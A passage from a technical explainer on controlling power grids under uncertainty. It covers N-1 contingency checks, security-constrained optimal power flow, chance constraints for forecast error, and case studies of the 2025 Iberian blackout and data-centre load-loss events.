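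The operator still doesn't know whether a line will fail tonight, but the option to react also makes that matter less. RP falls from 3 to 0.53 while WS stays at 0.03, so the value of perfect information falls from 2.97 to 0.5.

Non-anticipativity explains how the two kinds of plan are related. A feedback plan must take the same action in all scenarios that have looked alike so far. A fixed plan must take the same action in all scenarios, even after they have visibly diverged. Because that is a stricter constraint, if both use the same model and probabilities,

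$$WS \;\leq\; \text{cost of the best feedback plan} \;\leq\; \text{cost of the best fixed plan}$$

Replanning recovers some of the difference. A controller that carries out only the first action of each fixed plan, then measures again and replans, responds to failures as they occur. If its model is correct, replanning cannot raise the expected cost, because the controller can always keep to the old plan. But it chooses each first action as though it would not respond later. In the example, it therefore chooses B every evening at a cost of 3, although S with the rule would cost 0.53 on average.

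Rollout accounts for later reactions with little computation. The controller simulates a candidate action, then lets a simple rule, called the base policy, make all later decisions in each sampled future. With "start the generator if a line fails" as the base policy, rollout gives S its correct cost of 0.53. With "do nothing", it gives 10.5 again, so the method depends on having a reasonable base policy. Grid2Op's act-and-then-wait test amounts to a rollout with "do nothing" as the base policy.

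A planner can use tree search to look for the later decisions instead of assuming them. To plan with feedback, it needs a tree that branches over events as well as actions, so that each event can have its own response. The number of combinations then grows very quickly. The 14-substation grid studied by Zetto and colleagues has 203 distinct actions and 20 lines. If each step can bring either no failure or the loss of one line, there are 203 × 21, or 4,263, combinations per step and about 18 million for two steps. Their baseline agent ran at most 250 simulations per step. Varaiya and Wets describe the same exponential growth in stochastic programs with many stages, and say the only possible remedy is decomposition, which means splitting the problem into smaller ones.

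A tree that branches over actions alone avoids most of this computation. Grid2Op suggests Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree by repeated sampling, as one use for its forecast environment. That environment holds a single forecast and presumably no new attacks, so a search inside it compares sequences of actions against one course of events. With no alternative events to react to, the search produces a fixed plan, however large the tree.

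Feedback planning has its own way of going wrong, which is to assume reactions that will not work. If the warm generator starts in time with probability q, the expected cost of S is

$$0.5 + 0.01 \times [\,3q + 1000(1-q)\,]$$

S beats B only when q is above about 75%. When q is 50%, the expected cost of S is 5.5, and an operator who had counted on a perfect start would have been better off running the generator all evening.

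A search can also give its simulated controller too much knowledge. Suppose a planner draws a thousand scenarios, finds the best plan for each one separately and averages the costs. Each plan relies on knowing in advance whether a line will fail, so the average will come out near 0.03, the wait-and-see cost. No controller that has to choose at six o'clock can achieve that.

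## Can an agent check its action against every possible failure?

A controller that cannot know which power line will fail can still prepare for the loss of each one. It simulates its action with each line missing in turn, and accepts the action only if the grid stays within its limits every time. Grid operators have long worked this way under the rule of N-1 security, which says that a grid of N components should keep working if any one of them is lost.

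### Three forms of N-1 security

Operators don't all mean the same thing by the term, so Grid2Op's documentation sets out its own definitions. The first is the basic form already described, with a list that usually contains all the lines and transformers. After a failure, the flows settle within the limits without anyone having to act.

Keeping that much capacity in reserve is expensive, and a weaker form of the rule allows corrective action. Under this weaker rule, a grid is secure if, for each contingency on the list, the operator has at least one quick action, like opening or closing a switch, that would bring the grid back within its limits. The operator chooses the action after seeing what has failed, so it can be different for each contingency. "Do nothing" counts as a corrective action, so any grid that is secure under the stricter rule is also secure under the weaker one. But a grid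 can be secure under the weaker rule only, for example because the operator keeps a generator warm in case a line fails.

The third form requires that, for any contingency during an interval, some series of corrective actions can keep the grid within its limits until the interval ends. Grid2Op's developers explain that this can be checked one step at a time only when nothing on the grid carries over from one step to the next, and they give a storage unit as a case where this fails.

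To add invented numbers to their example, suppose a line fails for four hours and the only remedy is for a battery near the town to supply 20 megawatts. The battery holds 50 megawatt-hours, and each five-minute step uses about 1.7. A controller that tests each of the 48 steps separately, assuming a full battery each time, will find that the remedy always works. But the whole outage needs 80 megawatt-hours, so the battery runs out after two and a half hours and the remaining lines overload.

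Grid2Op's documentation also sketches code for testing a whole interval. The program disconnects one line at the start of an episode, lets an agent respond until the end without reconnecting that line, and repeats this for every line on the list. If the agent succeeds every time, the grid had a workable response to each loss. If the agent fails, the result is harder to interpret, because a better agent might have succeeded. Each run also follows a single recorded course of demand and starts with the line already disconnected, so a pass is little evidence that the grid could cope with losing a line at six in the evening, when the battery is already half empty. The definition also requires only that a suitable series of actions exists, and an operator who doesn't know the coming demand may not find it.

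### Screening actions against the list

An agent needs two nested loops to apply the first form to a decision, one over its candidate actions and one over the failures. The Grid2Op example agent that tests each action against five line losses works this way. It also has to delete any part of an action that would switch the lost line back on.

That agent counts the tests each action passes, whereas an N-1 rule rejects any action that fails a single test. On a stressed grid, the rule is likely to reject every candidate, so an agent also needs a way to rank them. Counting passes is crude because it treats a line at 101% of its limit, which may hold for a while, the same as a line at 140%. An agent could instead compare the worst overload each action would leave.

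Allowing corrective actions adds a third loop. Whenever a candidate action fails a test, the agent must search for a remedy it could apply after the failure, and it can reject the candidate only when no remedies are left to try.

### Building the list into the decision

Screening chooses among actions that somebody has already proposed. Security-constrained optimal power flow instead computes the cheapest operating plan that satisfies the list. Ordinary optimal power flow looks for the generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding any limit. The security-constrained version adds another copy of the grid for each contingency, with the failed component removed, and requires the limits to hold in all the copies at once:

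$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_K} C(u_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_0(u_0) \le 0, \quad h_k(u_k) \le 0, \quad |u_k - u_0| \le \Delta_k \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K$$

Here $u_0$ is the plan for normal operation and C is its cost. The plan after contingency k is $u_k$, and $h_k$ represents the limits that apply to the grid without the failed component. The last condition restricts how far the operator can move from the normal plan in the time available. The problem matches the first form of N-1 security if $\Delta_k$ is zero, because the operator cannot make any correction, and the second form if $\Delta_k$ is positive.

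On the two-line grid with a load of 100 megawatts, the solver would run the local generator at 20 megawatts, just enough to keep one line at its 80-megawatt limit if the other fails. Screening could only have selected the proposed 30 megawatts. If the generator can add 10 megawatts after the failure, before the overloaded line trips, the solver would run it at 10 megawatts beforehand.

The cost C covers only normal operation, and the formulation uses no probabilities. If both are on the list, a failure that happens once a century constrains the plan as tightly as one that happens every month. The operator therefore doesn't have to estimate how likely each failure is, but the only judgment left is which failures to list.

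A grid with 186 contingencies needs 187 copies of the power-flow equations. To avoid solving them all at once, a solver can start with a few contingencies, find the cheapest plan, test it against the full list and add any contingencies in which it violates a limit. Switching lines makes the problem much harder because each line is either in or out of service, whereas generator outputs can vary smoothly. With 186 lines, there are about $10^{56}$ combinations, not counting the ways to split busbars.

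### How fast the list grows

The number of ways to lose k lines out of n is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

A grid of 186 lines has 186 possible single losses, 17,205 pairs and 1,055,240 triples. An agent choosing among actions has to check each of these cases for every candidate action. The table uses 208 candidates, the size of the shortlist that the 2021 competition runner-up simulated, and assumes one millisecond per power-flow calculation.

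| Lines lost together | Combinations | Runs for 208 actions | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 186 | 38,688 | 39 seconds |
| Two | 17,205 | 3,578,640 | 1 hour |
| Three | 1,055,240 | 219,489,920 | 2.5 days |

With five minutes between decisions, one processor can easily check the single losses. Twelve could barely check the pairs, and the triples would need more than 700. If the agent also has to look for corrective actions by trying all 208 actions again after each single loss, the first row grows to about 8 million runs, or more than two hours.

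More computers would partly solve this, and the agent doesn't need to test every candidate against every pair. Once it has settled on one action, it can test that action against all 17,205 pairs in about 17 seconds. On most grids the action will fail the test, because some towns depend on two lines and lose their supply when both fail, whatever the controller does. Securing the grid against every pair would require building more lines. An operator who wants to look beyond single losses therefore has to decide which pairs matter, and that requires some idea of how likely they are.

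Learned models can make the screening faster. Dogoulis and Cordy's network predicts the effects of actions, not failures, but an engineer could train a similar one on grids with missing lines and run the exact solver only on the cases that look dangerous. Its average accuracy would be a poor measure of its safety. If 1% of the 38,688 combinations in the table's first row are violations, a network that labels every case safe is 99% accurate and misses all 387 violations.

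Missed violations are a bigger problem when the agent picks the action that looks best. Suppose 200 of the 208 candidates are unsafe and the network rejects 99% of those. Two unsafe actions get through alongside the eight safe ones, so one in five approved actions is unsafe. The unsafe ones may well be the cheapest, because they keep less in reserve, and a cost-minimizing agent will prefer them. To prevent this, the agent can run the exact solver on the chosen action with each of the 186 lines out, which takes a fifth of a second, and move on to the next candidate if the action fails. The network's mistakes can then waste money or time, but they can't put an action that violates the listed limits into service. The only violations that can still get through are those the exact solver can't detect either.

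### What a passed check leaves out

Treating failures as independent makes most pairs look negligible. If each line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, a particular pair should fail together once in 100 million hours. But many transmission towers carry two circuits. If such a tower falls once in a million hours, its two circuits fail together about a hundred times as often as calculated. This is why the EU guideline has operators list some failures with a common cause. Operators still have to notice the common cause, and two lines that cross the same dry forest or depend on the same faulty software update don't look related on a network diagram.

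Protection equipment can also malfunction. A contingency study removes one component and assumes that everything else stays connected as long as it is within its limits. But a relay (a device that triggers the disconnection of equipment) may have the wrong setting and trip a healthy generator. Errors like this can stay hidden for years because they have no effect until the grid is under stress, and then several may show up in the same minute.

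Another omission is that the power-flow calculation finds a state in which the grid could settle after a failure, but does not show whether the grid gets there. Generators may swing against one another, or a relay may act during the few seconds of disturbance, and prevent the grid from reaching that state. The simplest version, the DC approximation, also leaves out voltage differences. Cascades are difficult for a related reason. Each automatic disconnection changes the grid, so a study that stops at the first loss gives no information about the second.

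A voltage problem caused the blackout described below. Alternating current involves two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts, does useful work. Reactive power, measured in megavars, flows back and forth between the grid and equipment that stores energy in magnetic or electric fields. By convention, coils absorb it and capacitors produce it. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage and producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power can't travel far without causing large voltage differences, so operators have to control it close to the voltage problem. Power lines both absorb and produce it, but a heavily loaded line absorbs more than it produces, and a lightly loaded one may do the reverse.

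Taking load off the lines can push voltages up. An agent that checks only loading ratios would count the lighter loading as an improvement and miss the rise in voltage.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

About 55 million people lost power when the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators investigated and published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel's summary in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid cuts in generator output, but does not attribute any of it to a learned controller.

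Operators had checked the grid before the blackout. On the evening of 27 April, the owner of a generating unit in Andalusia declared it unavailable until the 29th, and another unit replaced it overnight. The next morning, the Spanish operator concluded from security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025). That left ten conventional plants to control the voltage, few of them in the southwest, where most of the wind and solar plants were. According to the industry research institute EPRI, the number of scheduled voltage-controlling units was the lowest recorded in 2025. The system was nevertheless N-1 secure in all the operators' coordination calculations that morning, according to the trade outlet Digital Substation's account of the final report.

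Those assessments depended on how the generators would behave, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, has said that its daily calculations always assumed they would comply with their obligations. Conventional plants in Spain had to absorb or produce reactive power on request, but Bialek reports that a number of them delivered less than 75% of the absorption the operator asked for and faced no penalty for this. Renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their active output and did not respond to the voltage.

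The trouble started with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing up and down several times a minute or faster. The operators followed a protocol agreed with France, reconnecting lines, cutting exports and changing the operating mode of the direct-current link to France. They also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltages had dipped during the swings. The protocol damped the oscillations, but the reconnected lines and lower exports left each line more lightly loaded. With fewer reactors absorbing reactive power as well, voltages rose, though they stayed within the permitted range.

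The table follows the timings in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Bialek's account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | An oscillation at 0.63 cycles per second starts and lasts about five minutes. Investigators trace it to the controls of a renewable plant. |
| 12:19 | A slower oscillation, between Iberia and eastern Europe, lasts about three minutes. |
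| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect. |
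| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the Iberian grid is alone and collapsing. |

There was no dramatic failure between 12:32:00 and the first large trip. The renewable plants were lowering their output, and because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to output, that absorption fell too. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate this loss at about 100 megavars, assuming a typical power factor of 0.98. The generation behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars. When that generation disconnected, the voltage rose again and brought other plants closer to tripping, and each plant that tripped also stopped absorbing reactive power.

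Automatic load shedding then raised the voltage further. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, on the assumption that the grid is short of generation, but those customers' equipment had also been absorbing reactive power, which helped hold the voltage down. The investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid.

The operators could do very little by this stage. Only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had to switch the rest by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. The operator had asked for another gas plant to start, but Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) says it needed an hour and a half. Such a plant can't start in time to stop a cascade that takes 27 seconds from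 the Granada trip to full separation. EPRI says automated contingency analysis typically runs on a schedule, such as every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event triggers it. Even a perfect analysis on that schedule could easily have missed the whole cascade.

### Was it on the list?

Red Eléctrica attributes the blackout to multiple factors that "go beyond the N-1 criterion". Its report lists 18 circumstances and numbers the failures among them from N-1 to N-12. The first is the oscillation, the third the conventional generators' failure to absorb enough reactive power, the sixth the Granada trip, and the last the loss of nuclear generation.

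Red Eléctrica has a stake in this reading. In April 2026, the Spanish competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against it and several power companies over possible breaches of electricity law, and Bialek reported in August that the results were not yet known. The count is also a misleading measure of bad luck, because the failures were not independent. Red Eléctrica's own report describes how each disconnection raised the voltage and caused others. Twelve independent failures would be extremely improbable, and a list of every way to lose 12 of 186 components would have about 2.5 billion billion entries.

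Taken alone, the Granada trip looks like an ordinary contingency, the loss of one transformer and the generation behind it. By Red Eléctrica's figures, the transmission-side voltage rose from 417.9 to 424 kilovolts, below the Spanish limit of 435. A steady-state study of this single loss would probably have found no violation. It would have been right about the transmission voltage but missed the start of the cascade, because the overvoltage relay that tripped was responding to the voltage at a different point. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's settings had not adjusted quickly enough as the grid recovered from the earlier low voltages, leaving the voltage too high on the plant's side while it was normal on the transmission side. According to ENTSO-E, many protection settings also diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs.

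The simulations were probably both incomplete and wrong. They were incomplete because nobody had entered this sequence of events. They also wrongly assumed that generators would absorb what they were supposed to, so even with the right sequence, the same model would have given voltages lower than the real ones.

The margin for such errors was small. Spain allows its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and generators must withstand 440 for at least an hour. A fully compliant plant might therefore disconnect only 5 kilovolts above a voltage the operator considered normal. Some plants tripped earlier than they should have.

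Whether anyone could have foreseen the event is disputed. Red Eléctrica wrote that nothing at noon could have "remotely predicted" what followed. But in the same report it describes an incident shortly after 11:00 that day, when voltages rose by about 30 kilovolts in some places and transformers at two railway substations tripped although the transmission voltage was within range. It calls this a possible prelude to the later trips. The industry outlet Enlit reports that the panel also found generators in Spain had fallen short of the expected reactive power before 28 April. The contributing factors were therefore known, even if nobody had seen them combine. One reason, according to Bialek, is that engineers had traditionally treated low voltage as the main danger and had given much less attention to high voltage.

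### Screening for what happens next

Much of what followed the Granada trip in this blackout was a consequence of it, so a simulation that included the relays and the generators' real behavior could in principle have started from that one listed failure and computed the rest. This would have been a better way to catch the blackout than listing more simultaneous losses. Full dynamic simulation can compute such consequences, but it requires a separate nonlinear calculation for every event and operating point, which limits how many actions an operator can test as conditions change.

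Albustami and Taha developed a faster method for analyzing overvoltage cascades. For each candidate event, including the operator's own switching, it estimates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short window in which the relay could act. If a relay would trip, the method adds the effect of that trip and checks the other relays again. It uses a linearized model, so each event requires solving a set of linear equations instead of running a full simulation. Where relay data are missing, it uses bounds, and it identifies the plants it cannot show to be safe.

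They tested it on four benchmark systems and on a simulated grid with 2,000 buses (connection points) that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. It flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relay window in full nonlinear simulation, and it never classified a plant as safe that then tripped in that window. On the four benchmarks, every fast reactive-power correction it classified as feasible prevented the trips.

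The screening method missed no trips, which is an excellent result, but the tests were run by its developers on simulated grids, with the mechanism known in advance. The method also needs a list of starting events and reasonable data on the relays, and the Spanish operator could not observe generators smaller than 1 megawatt. It excludes thermal overloads, frequency-only events and the more familiar collapse from low voltage, so an operator would have to run it alongside the ordinary line check. An agent that used both could still miss a failure caused by a mechanism that neither models.

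## Can an agent allow for demand it cannot predict?

Every contingency check so far has used a single figure for demand. On the two-line grid, each line can carry 80 megawatts, and demand was assumed to be 100 megawatts. The cheapest secure plan ran the local generator at 20 megawatts, so that one line would carry exactly 80 if the other failed. But if demand is as likely to be above 100 as below it, this plan overloads the remaining line after half of all failures.

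The figure of 100 megawatts is a point forecast, a single best guess. It doesn't include the likely forecast error, the difference between actual and forecast demand. Suppose demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 megawatts and a standard deviation of 8, so that it is within 8 megawatts of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. The table shows the probability of an overload after a line fails.

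| Local generation | Demand that the grid can just supply | Chance of overload after a line loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 100 MW | 50% |
| 30 MW | 110 MW | 10.6% |
| 38.6 MW | 118.6 MW | 1% |
| 44.7 MW | 124.7 MW | 0.1% |

Going from 30 to 38.6 megawatts makes an overload about ten times less likely, and the next tenfold reduction takes only another 6 megawatts. So few extra megawatts are enough because large errors are very rare in a normal distribution, but they may be more common in practice.

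### How large forecast errors are

PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, publishes its average load forecast error every month. In *System Operations Report*, Smith and Kimmel (2026) put the hourly error for the first seven months of 2026 between 1.34% (May) and 1.76% (February). They also report that June's error was 1.63% over all hours but 2.09% at the peak, which shows that peaks can be harder to forecast. PJM also overestimated demand, with relatively high errors, during a winter storm in late January (RTO Insider, *load forecast error*, 2026).

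If these are average absolute errors and the errors are roughly normal, the standard deviation of PJM's errors is about 2%. The example uses 8% because a single town is harder to forecast than a region, where many local errors cancel out. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) warns that lines and substations could be damaged if forecasts miss unexpected local changes.

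Averages also don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) points out that standard measures penalise a forecast that is 100 megawatts too high as much as one that is 100 too low, although forecasting too high usually only wastes money. It proposes also reporting how much extra capacity would cover 99.5% of the under-forecasts.

Recorded demand can be revised after the event. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) uses data from 36 European bidding zones, where one load figure appears an hour after real time and a settled one up to three months later. It cites earlier work showing that the first figure is lower in most countries. An operator who checks forecasts only against the first figure could therefore be underestimating demand without noticing. The paper also cites evidence that operators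 can correct part of their errors using only the history of those errors.

Controllable generators have to supply net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) estimates separate error distributions for load, wind and solar and merges them by convolution, which adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that give the same total error. This assumes that the three errors are independent, and in data from the New York grid their correlations were close to zero. If the town in the example had a wind farm whose error had a standard deviation of 6 megawatts, independent of the error in demand, the standard deviation of the net load error would be √(8² + 6²), or 10 megawatts, rather than the sum of the two, 14.

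### Testing against higher demand

The easiest way to allow for forecast error is to simulate each action at higher demand. The stress test from Grid2Op's developers raises demand in steps of up to 10%. They link the test to forecast error and suggest stressing the grid in the direction the forecast is likely to be wrong.

With one line out, 30 megawatts of local generation is just enough to pass the test when demand is 10% above forecast. The test does not use the standard deviation of demand, which affects how often demand will exceed that level. If the standard deviation is 4 megawatts, this will happen only 0.6% of the time, but if it is 16 megawatts, it will happen 27% of the time.

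The test can also make an action look safer than it is. Grid2Op's example code scales up generation along with demand, so the local generator would rise from 30 to 33 megawatts and the line would carry 77 instead of 80. If nobody has arranged for the generator to produce those extra 3 megawatts, the line would still carry 80. Raising demand everywhere by the same percentage also misses cases where demand rises in one district and falls in another, which can overload a line without changing total demand.

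The agent can also sample many possible demands and choose an action that works for all of them. If the samples come from the same distribution as real demand, the chance that the next demand exceeds the largest of N samples is 1/(N + 1) on average, so 99 samples give an average risk of 1%. However, the risk may be higher for a particular set of samples if its demands happen to be low. To be 95% sure that the risk is at most 1%, the agent needs 299 samples, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05.

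The earlier check of 208 actions against 186 line losses took 39 seconds at one millisecond per run. Repeating it for 299 demands takes over three hours. Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues (2015), in *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints*, add that the answer depends on which samples are drawn, so the same problem can produce different plans with different costs. The advantage of sampling is that it does not require assuming a bell curve.

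The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses forecast errors to decide how much reserve capacity to buy. For the reserve that balances short-term fluctuations, a draft methodology from ERCOT (2025) starts from the 95th percentile of net-load forecast errors in the same month of the previous two years. For two other kinds of reserve, ERCOT (2025) describes a Monte Carlo (random-sampling) simulation that takes forecast errors and forced outages as inputs and produces a requirement for each hour of the day in each month.

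ERCOT's independent market monitor (IMM) thought these requirements were far too high. IMM's *Comments on ERCOT's 2026 AS Methodology* (2025) calculated that ERCOT would buy 133% more than it needed to meet a "1-in-10" standard for disconnecting customers. The monitor used the error of a one-hour forecast, while ERCOT used that of a six-hour forecast. The right choice depends largely on how fast the operator can respond. If more plants can start within an hour, the operator doesn't need to hold reserves for an error it will see several hours ahead.

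In July 2026, ERCOT (2026) disclosed that problems in the optimisation and mistakes in processing the forecast errors had made its model understate the uncertainty. The corrected model would have required about 3,700 megawatts more reserve in an average hour. ERCOT had seen no reliability problems from the shortfall. That fits the monitor's view but is weak evidence for it, because even a grid that falls well short of the standard can be expected to run for a few months without trouble.

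### A limit on the probability of overload

Instead of sampling, a planner can write the acceptable risk directly into the optimisation. This is called a chance constraint:

$$P(\text{flow} \le \text{limit}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. If errors are normal with a mean of zero, this is equivalent to

$$\text{forecast flow} + z\sigma \le \text{limit}$$

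where σ is the standard deviation of the flow and z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. It is 1.28 for a 10% risk, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. In the two-line example with one line out and g megawatts of local generation, a 1% risk requires

$$(100 - g) + 2.33 \times 8 \le 80$$

so g must be at least 38.6 megawatts.

Roald and colleagues call zσ the uncertainty margin, because it reduces the capacity the plan can use. In their formulation, the planner can compute every margin in advance and then solve a problem no more complex than the ordinary security-constrained one. A better forecast reduces the standard deviation, σ. If σ fell from 8 megawatts to 6, the margin would shrink from 18.6 megawatts to 14.

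The test used a standard 118-bus grid and 2,207 sets of real forecast errors from Austria, scaled up to a standard deviation of 20% of the forecast load. The target was a violation probability of at most 10% for each limit. A plan that ignored forecast errors violated some limits 80% of the time. With margins based on a normal distribution, every limit's violation probability stayed below 11%, even though statistical tests showed that most of the line and generator deviations were probably not normally distributed. Each margin depends on only one point of the distribution, and the normal curve fitted well at that point.

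This is a good result for such a simple method, but the method was scored on the same data used to set its margins, so it could perform worse on new data. A 10% risk is also lenient, and a bell curve that matches real errors well at the 10% point can match them badly at the 0.1% point, where there is much less data to check it against.

Like a count of passed contingency tests, a chance constraint also ignores the size of a violation.

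### When large errors are more common

Roald and colleagues derived multipliers to replace z when the planner is less sure about the shape of the error distribution. The table applies them to the two-line example, with a 1% risk and a standard deviation of 8 megawatts throughout.

| What the planner assumes about the errors | Multiplier | Margin | Local generation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 2.33 | 18.6 MW | 38.6 MW |
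| Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom | 2.65 | 21.2 MW | 41.2 MW |
| Symmetric, with one peak | 4.71 | 37.7 MW | 57.7 MW |
| One peak | 6.59 | 52.7 MW | 72.7 MW |
| Only the mean and standard deviation | 9.95 | 79.6 MW | 99.6 MW |

Student's t-distribution resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common. Using it instead of the normal distribution adds less than 3 megawatts to the margin at a 1% risk, but raises the margin from 25 megawatts to 41 at 0.1%. At 10%, it gives a smaller margin because more of its errors are close to zero. An operator therefore can't tell from frequent, small violations whether the margin for rare ones is adequate.

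The last three rows are distributionally robust, meaning the limit holds for every distribution that fits the description. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the local generator must cover almost all of the load. The worst case behind this figure is a town that draws 99.2 megawatts on 99 evenings out of 100 and 179.6 megawatts on the other. A town with one very large customer that rarely draws power might behave like this, but no ordinary town does.

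Ordinary robust optimisation requires a plan to work for every level of demand in a range the planner chooses. It uses no probabilities. For a range of 76 to 124 megawatts, three standard deviations either way, the generator must supply 44 megawatts. As with any stated set of disturbances, the guarantee holds only within the range. The method can also be wasteful when there are several uncertain sites. If the town has four districts that each draw 25 megawatts, give or take 12, a plan that covers every combination needs 68 megawatts of local generation, because all four could reach their maximum together.

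More recently, Yi, Maldonado and Subramanyam (2025), in *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation*, approximated the actual shape of wind forecast errors with a mixture of several bell curves. They fitted the mixture to the quantities that affect each limit instead of to every wind farm at once. They aimed for a 5% risk of violating each limit and measured the worst violation rate on held-out data.

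With normal errors, the method met the target. With Cauchy errors, whose tails are so heavy that no standard deviation exists, the limit broken most often was broken in just under 10% of cases, compared with about 20% for the older approach. On real wind data from the NordPool exchange, the method again beat the older approach but did worse than on the Cauchy errors. The real data covered only 15 days and had a skewed distribution, so the worse result may be due more to the shortage of data than to the method. Still, the actual risk on the real data was more than 10% when the stated risk was 5%, and the study treated demand as perfectly known.

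### Many sites and many limits

Part of the margin depends on how errors at different sites move together. *Network-Aware Flexibility Requests for Distribution-Level Flexibility Markets* (2021) gives the margin as

$$z\sqrt{b^{\top} \Sigma\, b}$$

where b lists how strongly each site affects the flow on the line and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the size of each site's error and how the errors vary together.

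Suppose each of the town's four districts has a standard deviation of 4 megawatts. If their errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 8, as before. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a cold front reaches them all at once, the standard deviation of the total rises to 12.6 and the generator needs to supply 49.4 megawatts. A planner who assumed independence and provided only 38.6 megawatts would face a 7% risk of overload instead of 1%.

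Correlation between demand errors can also help. If extra demand in one district increases the flow on a line and extra demand in another reduces it, the effects of errors that move together partly cancel. The planner therefore has to know which sites have correlated errors and where those sites are on the network.

The risk of exceeding at least one limit also depends on how many limits there are. In Roald and colleagues' formulation, each limit has its own chance constraint. With 186 lines, each with a 1% risk of overload, the chance that at least one is overloaded would be 85% if the overloads were independent. The real figure is usually lower, because one error can affect many lines together and most lines run well below their limits.

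A planner who wants a 1% risk for the whole grid can divide it by 186 and use the result as the risk for each line. The total risk then stays within 1% however the overloads are related, because the probability of at least one overload can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for each line. The smaller risk per line raises z to 3.87, and on a line with a standard deviation of 8 megawatts the margin grows from 18.6 megawatts to 31. With the Student's t-distribution from the table, it grows to about 86. The margin for such a small risk depends on the extreme tail, where the choice of distribution makes the most difference and the data are scarcest.

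### When failures and high demand coincide

All these margins assume that line failures are independent of demand, but the two are often related. Hot weather, for example, can increase demand for air conditioning and make equipment more likely to fail.

Suppose that 10% of evenings are hot, and that on those evenings demand averages 112 megawatts and a line fails 6% of the time. On other evenings, demand averages 98.7 megawatts and a line fails 0.44% of the time. With a standard deviation of 6.9 megawatts within each group, yearly demand still has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, and lines still fail on 1% of evenings. But 60% of the failures happen on hot evenings. With 38.6 megawatts of local generation, demand is too high for a single line on only about 2% of all evenings, but on about 10% of evenings when a line fails. A controller that draws demand and failures separately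 from their yearly records will underestimate how often demand is too high when a line fails.

Here the weather causes both events. A failure can also change demand directly.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Automatic equipment tried three times at each end to put the line back into service, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each fault correctly within 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres.

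Data centres are sensitive to voltage dips, and their own protection, not the utilities' equipment, had switched this load to backup power. Some sites also count the dips and, typically after three in one minute, move to backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Frequency and voltage rose, though not to dangerous levels, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down.

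NERC attributes most of the loss to the way the automatic reconnection attempts interacted with these counters. With only one attempt, made at both ends at the same time, there would have been two dips, and the counters would presumably not have reached three. The change in demand therefore depended on both the fault and a setting the grid's owners had chosen.

The same thing has since happened on a larger scale. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure disabled a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. This raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 megawatts to 96,205, a drop of about 3,800 (the figures for the two waves are preliminary and add up to slightly more). As in Iberia, disconnections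 raised the voltage and led to more disconnections, but here the equipment that disconnected was consuming power instead of generating it. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

The drop was only 3.8% of PJM's load, and a forecast error of that size would be poor but not extraordinary. The event was dangerous because the change was sudden and concentrated in one area. It barely shows in the monthly statistics. *System Operations Report* (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026) gives an average hourly error of 1.60% for July, slightly lower than June's.

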